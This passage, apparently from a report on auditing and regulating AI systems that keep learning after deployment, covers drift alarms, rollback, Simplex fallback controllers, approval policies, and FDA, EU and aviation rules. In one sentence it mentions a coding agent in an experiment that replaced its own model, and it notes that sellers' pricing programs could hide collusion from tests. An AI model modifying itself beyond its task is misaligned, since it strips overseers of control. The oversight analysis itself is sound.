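The direct measurement for a market is the margin between price and cost. As in the petrol study, a regulator could compare margins across markets where no station, one station or both stations have adopted the software. This comparison needs many similar markets and comes after buyers have already paid. For an earlier warning, the regulator could run copies of all the sellers' programs against each other in a simulated market, which would supply the reactions missing from a recorded log. Hartline and colleagues are sceptical of testing programs on artificial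 inputs, because real inputs are too varied to cover and a seller could hide collusion from the test. The simulation has the same weaknesses. It can reveal a combination of programs that drives prices up, but a clean result covers only the combinations and conditions that the regulator tried, and the programs will keep learning after the trial ends.

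## Limiting change and deciding who approves it

When an alarm goes off, the operator usually has to act before knowing whether the learner is failing or adapting. The operator should first save a snapshot of the learner and its recent inputs, because any response that changes the weights destroys evidence. The operator can then slow or stop learning, return to the reference version, or hand the task to a simpler system.

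### What each response loses

Suppose the beam unit is learning at a rate of 0.01 when the beam starts to bend. A test on the inputs can raise an alarm after about 27 inputs. If the operator cuts the learning rate to 0.001 at that point, the response to (1, 1) stays above the required 1.2 until around input 1,820 instead of 207. The operator gains time to investigate, but useful learning slows by the same factor. A unit that had already gone wrong would take ten times as long to recover. (Kashif and colleagues would trigger such a slowdown whenever the weight-change ratio passed a threshold.)

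Stopping the learning freezes the weights, which helps only if they are still good. If the operator waits until the response has fallen to 1.2, the weights are already 32 degrees away from the sum of the gauges, and bending accounts for 54% of the variance in the output. A unit frozen at that point will keep mixing load and bending.

Freezing the weights can also harm a system, even when those weights are good. Dittrich and colleagues' walking robot stumbled when they paused its weight updates, because its gait depended on them continuing to oscillate. A flight controller that stops learning just as a tail surface jams will keep using the corrections it learned when the tail worked.

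Returning to the reference version restores the beam unit's response to 1.41 but discards everything the unit has learned since approval. If learning stays on and the beam is still bending, the unit will fail again in a similar way. The operator therefore has to restore the old weights and either switch learning off or remove the cause.

Rolling back a larger system needs to restore all of its parts. After representational drift, an output connection may have changed along with the internal units it reads. Restoring only the internal units would leave that connection reading the wrong ones, so a partial rollback could break a working system.

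### A simple controller in reserve

In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine, with a much simpler, verified one as backup. A switch allows the complex controller to act only while the simple one could still bring the machine back to a safe state.

For example, a learning controller might drive a cart along a track that ends at a wall. The simple controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared, and the switch checks the cart every half second. At 4 metres per second, the cart needs 4 metres to stop, but a switch that waited until the wall was 4 metres away could act too late. Before the next check, the learner could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, moving the cart 2.25 metres and raising its speed to 5 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes another 6.25 metres. The switch must therefore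 hand over to the simple controller if the wall is less than 8.5 metres away at a check.

The calculation uses no loss, labels or knowledge of the learner's weights, so the design suits local learning. It also avoids the mistake in NASA's simulated failure, where the monitor reacted too late. However, it limits performance, because the cart can never approach the wall quickly, even if the learner could do so safely.

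The guarantee also depends on the condition of the brakes. If wear halves the deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs 14.75 metres to stop, and the verified switch acts too late. A fault that makes adaptation necessary may therefore disable the fallback, so the auditor should also test the fallback on the damaged machine.

The beam's fallback is a simple fixed circuit that adds the two gauges. Other systems can use a limit on outputs. *Governing AI that actually listens*, an opinion article by Mavračić, founder of the company Symbiotic Dynamics, gives the example of an insulin device whose built-in rules block a risky dose and alert a clinician. Such a limit works no matter how the weights have changed, but it catches only the dangers its designers wrote rules for, and a patient who needs the blocked dose has to wait for the clinician.

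### Choosing a response automatically

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, object that monitoring usually ends with an alarm. Their controller, Drift2Act, chooses among seven actions, each with a cost in units: doing nothing (0), obtaining a label (0.05), recalibrating the model's confidence (0.2), handing cases to a person (0.3), adapting to recent inputs (1), rolling back (1.5) and retraining (12).

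The controller compares the last 256 inputs with 2,048 reference inputs to estimate whether the inputs have changed, the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, or the problem affects only one subgroup. The type of change matters because adaptation is not always the remedy. In simulated trials used to set up the controller, adapting scored a benefit of 0.70 when only the inputs had changed but 0.30 when their relation to the correct answers had.

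A separate safety check can overrule that choice. The controller requests labels for a random sample from a recent window of 1,024 cases and calculates an upper bound on the error rate:

upper bound = error rate in the sample + √(ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of labels and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The formula divides δ among all possible sample sizes, so the controller may keep adding labels until it is satisfied. If the bound is at most 20%, the system carries on and may use the cheap actions. If it is higher, people take over the cases, and the controller schedules a rollback or, if it rolled back too recently, retraining.

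Lamaakal and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, a synthetic stream and product reviews, with labels arriving 50 steps late. These are their results for tissue images from a series of hospitals:

| Policy | Steps with error above 20% | Steps to recover | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Adapt all the time | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
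| Drift2Act without the safety check | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

The ranking is plausible, but the numbers don't fit the definitions. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps from the start of a change until the error rate is back within the limit. A recovery time of 62 should therefore mean at least 62 steps above the limit, not 0.

The safety check also could never certify an error rate below 20% unless the controller pools labels from different steps, because it requests at most 64 labels at a time. Even if all 64 answers are correct, the bound on the error rate is about 31% at the first step and 45% by the thousandth, because the formula also divides δ among the steps. To certify a rate below 20%, the controller would need about 180 error-free labels at the first step and about 370 at the thousandth.

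These results are weak evidence that the controller works as described, but an auditor can still use its central idea that permission to operate lapses unless fresh evidence renews it. The method needs only a score between 0 and 1 for each case, so the auditor can score cases by the written criterion instead of a loss. For the beam unit, the auditor could apply randomly chosen known loads to a copy of the latest snapshot and count how often the reading is too far off.

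### How small approvals add up

After a rollback or a successful adaptation, somebody has to decide whether the new weights may become the approved ones. Judging each change against the previous version is risky. Suppose a classifier starts at 90% accuracy and every update may be half a point worse than the version it replaces. Twenty updates can all pass and leave the accuracy at 80%. With m_t for the accuracy after update t and ε for the permitted loss,

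m_t ≥ m_{t−1} − ε at every step guarantees only m_20 ≥ m_0 − 20ε.

If every update has to satisfy m_t ≥ m_0 − ε instead, the accuracy never falls below 89.5%.

A smaller margin slows the decline but requires more labelled cases to test. Suppose two versions are both 90% accurate and the auditor tests them on separate cases. The auditor needs about 45,000 labelled cases for each version to have an 80% chance of showing, with a 5% risk of error, that the new one is no more than half a percentage point worse.

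In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this effect, which drug researchers call bio-creep. They simulated software that classified patients as ill or healthy. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) nor specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell by more than five points and at least one of them improved.

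In the first simulation, each proposal lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures took turns. Every proposal was therefore acceptable next to its predecessor, although each pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved for ten rounds at a time. The final sensitivities, averaged over 50 runs, were:

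| Approval policy | Steadily worse proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each candidate with the first version prevented the steady decline, as the arithmetic predicts. But in the second simulation it allowed the software to lose much of what it had gained, because a version could be much worse than the best one so far and still beat the first. An auditor should therefore keep the first version as a minimum standard and also compare each candidate with every version approved since.

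Repeated testing is also risky because some bad updates will pass by luck. In the last policy in the table, Feng and colleagues control this risk with an error budget. Each new candidate uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test falls outside a moving window. A second proposed policy also adds to the budget whenever an update proves clearly better than the previous benchmark. Both policies delay good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75% over the run under the first of these policies, 77% when updates had to match only the latest version, and 79% when every update passed.

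Both policies failed in a simulation where the ranking of versions kept changing and proposals that were worse on average looked better at certain times. The updated software ended at 63% sensitivity, compared with 77% for software that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier error control holds only if the data distribution stays the same, and looks for policies that tolerate shifts.

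Such shifts will be common for a learner in service, since its purpose is to adapt to them. It also changes too often for anyone to test each update. A practical compromise is to treat a daily or weekly snapshot as the candidate and run the older approved snapshots on the same recent inputs, so that all versions are compared under current conditions. Between approvals, only the limits on change and the live tests protect the user.

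The supplier shouldn't have final approval of a new reference version. Feng and colleagues point out that manufacturers have used modifications to hinder comparison with competitors, extend patents and sell products as new. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and an automatic policy could handle updates in between.

### Medical devices in the United States

American law already allows a form of advance approval for medical devices. A manufacturer can send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, an approved device then needs no further submission for a change consistent with the plan, provided the device remains safe and effective. The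 FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains what the agency expects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new submission.

Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to research covering 2023 to 2025 described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. In *AI as health care*, the law firm Hogan Lovells lists final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general as one of the FDA's priorities for 2026.

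A local learner without a global loss could fit this system. FDA (2024) defines AI as a machine-based system that serves "a given set of human-defined objectives", and a person can define the purpose of a heart monitor even if its learning rule minimizes nothing. The written criterion would then take the place of a loss.

The simplest way to comply is to have one copy of the network learn from the patient while a fixed copy runs the monitor. The monitor adopts a new snapshot of the learning copy only after that snapshot passes the tests in the plan. The evidence would be the update code, trials on copies, the results for each snapshot and a working rollback. However, the patient has to wait for each improvement. If learning has to take effect immediately, the manufacturer must show that every state the device can reach within its limits is acceptable, which is much harder.

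### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", so a local learner can fall under the law even if it has no written loss. Two provisions cover learning while a system is in use, and both apply to high-risk systems, such as those in medical devices, recruitment and critical infrastructure.

Under Article 15, the provider of a system that continues to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This risk is small for a strain gauge, because its output doesn't affect the beam. It is greater for a program that decides which job applicants a company interviews, because the program may learn only from the people it selected. Its provider would need to test copies of it in a simulated environment, since a recorded log doesn't change in response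 to their decisions.

Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes in a system that continues to learn do not count as one if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The beam unit's maker could not convincingly argue that supplying its published formula was enough, even though the unit's move from load to bending follows from that formula. The exemption refers to predetermined changes in the system "and its performance", and the performance depends on the inputs as well as the formula.

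A provider of a local learner could comply by documenting limits on the system's behaviour, such as a minimum response of 1.2 with the original sign. It would also document the update rule, the approved range of inputs and what happens when the system reaches a limit. The provider would use test results and tamper-evident logs to show that the system stayed within its limits. If the system crossed one, the provider could no longer rely on the exemption.

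*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices.

### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which stays the same in operation, from learning AI, which continues to change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that engineers train beforehand and freeze at approval.

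Whether a system counts as learned depends on when it learns, not on which rule it uses. A network that a manufacturer trains with a Hebbian rule and then freezes is a learned system. The manufacturer could offer the usual evidence, including requirements, documented training data and tests of the final weights. If there is no loss function, it could state the requirements in terms of behaviour.

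The European paper offers no comparable path for a controller that keeps learning in flight. Its maker could instead base the safety case on a Simplex arrangement. This means verifying the simple controller and the switch, and assuming that the learner may command anything. The international standards body ASTM has a standard for this approach, F3269. The evidence would be a proof or exhaustive tests of the switch, measured delays, and flight trials of the handover with damaged controls. The flight trials matter because damage changes what the remaining control surfaces can do, as the F-15 flights show.

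### Building limits into hardware

Kashif and colleagues want designers to build audit functions into neuromorphic chips from the start. They propose protected storage for logs, mechanisms for tracing activity across many devices, and fixed limits on energy use. These would work while the chip runs, which matters for devices that are rarely online and have little human oversight.

An energy ceiling is the weakest of these ideas. It could limit how much a chip computes, but harmful learning can take very little energy. In the million-connection network described earlier, changing ten weights reversed every answer.

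A lock on individual weights would be more useful. The research chip ODIN nearly has one already, since it stores a bit for each connection that turns learning on or off. A designer could protect that bit and switch learning off for the connections that must not change, such as the ten output weights. But many small changes to other weights could have the same effect as changing the locked ones, so the auditor would still need to test behaviour.

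Kashif and colleagues also propose rules that depend on architecture. Regulators would classify systems by whether their weights are static, learned continuously or changed through analogue processes, and adjust the risk assessment accordingly. This makes practical sense because an auditor can copy a digital weight exactly but not an analogue one, and the evidence should reflect that difference.

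Architecture, however, is a poor guide to which systems need oversight. The beam unit would fail in the same way if it were a few lines of code on an ordinary processor, while a neuromorphic chip with fixed weights would not. The coding agent in Irregular's experiment replaced its own model on conventional hardware. A requirement aimed at neuromorphic chips would not cover the code or the agent, and a manufacturer could avoid it by moving the same learning rule to another type of processor.

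Kashif and colleagues themselves raise cost as another objection. Neuromorphic chips are expensive to design and made in small runs, and separate certification in each country could reduce the number of suppliers, raise prices and delay the low-power hardware that governments want. They recommend international coordination. It would also help to require oversight when a system changes in service, and to use its architecture only to decide what evidence the auditor needs.

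### Who is liable for what a system learns

In the Mint column on models that update themselves, the Indian technology lawyer Rahul Matthan argues that responsibility should pass to the deployer, the organization that puts a self-changing model to use. He compares developers with electricity companies, whose liability ends at the meter even if a household's wiring starts a fire. He says models tend to forget their safeguards as they keep learning, so developers would first have to build safeguards that survive this. Deployers would then be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they took.

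His argument is strongest where the deployer chooses what the system learns. He imagines a law firm that trains a model on every opinion it writes, until the model becomes exceptionally good at finding loopholes that criminals could exploit. The developer never sees those documents, and strict liability would give the firm a reason to monitor how its model changes.

The comparison with electricity is weaker for a local learner. A household's appliances don't change how the power station works, but a deployer's inputs do change the learner, through an update rule the developer chose. The beam's owner did nothing unusual by letting it bend. If the manufacturer sold the unit as a load sensor, the fault lies in a rule that could turn it into something else, and under Matthan's proposal the owner might pay for that design flaw.

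The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability merely because the harmful behaviour developed later.

The records from an audit could help divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the deployer. A replay that fails to reproduce the weights suggests a fault or an intrusion. If the replay reproduces them and the inputs stayed within the range the manufacturer approved, the manufacturer has to explain its design. If the deployer exposed the system to inputs outside that range or ignored an alarm, the case against the deployer is stronger. A deployer who accepts liability without access to the update code and the logs could not make any of these arguments,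 so the purchase contract should guarantee that access.
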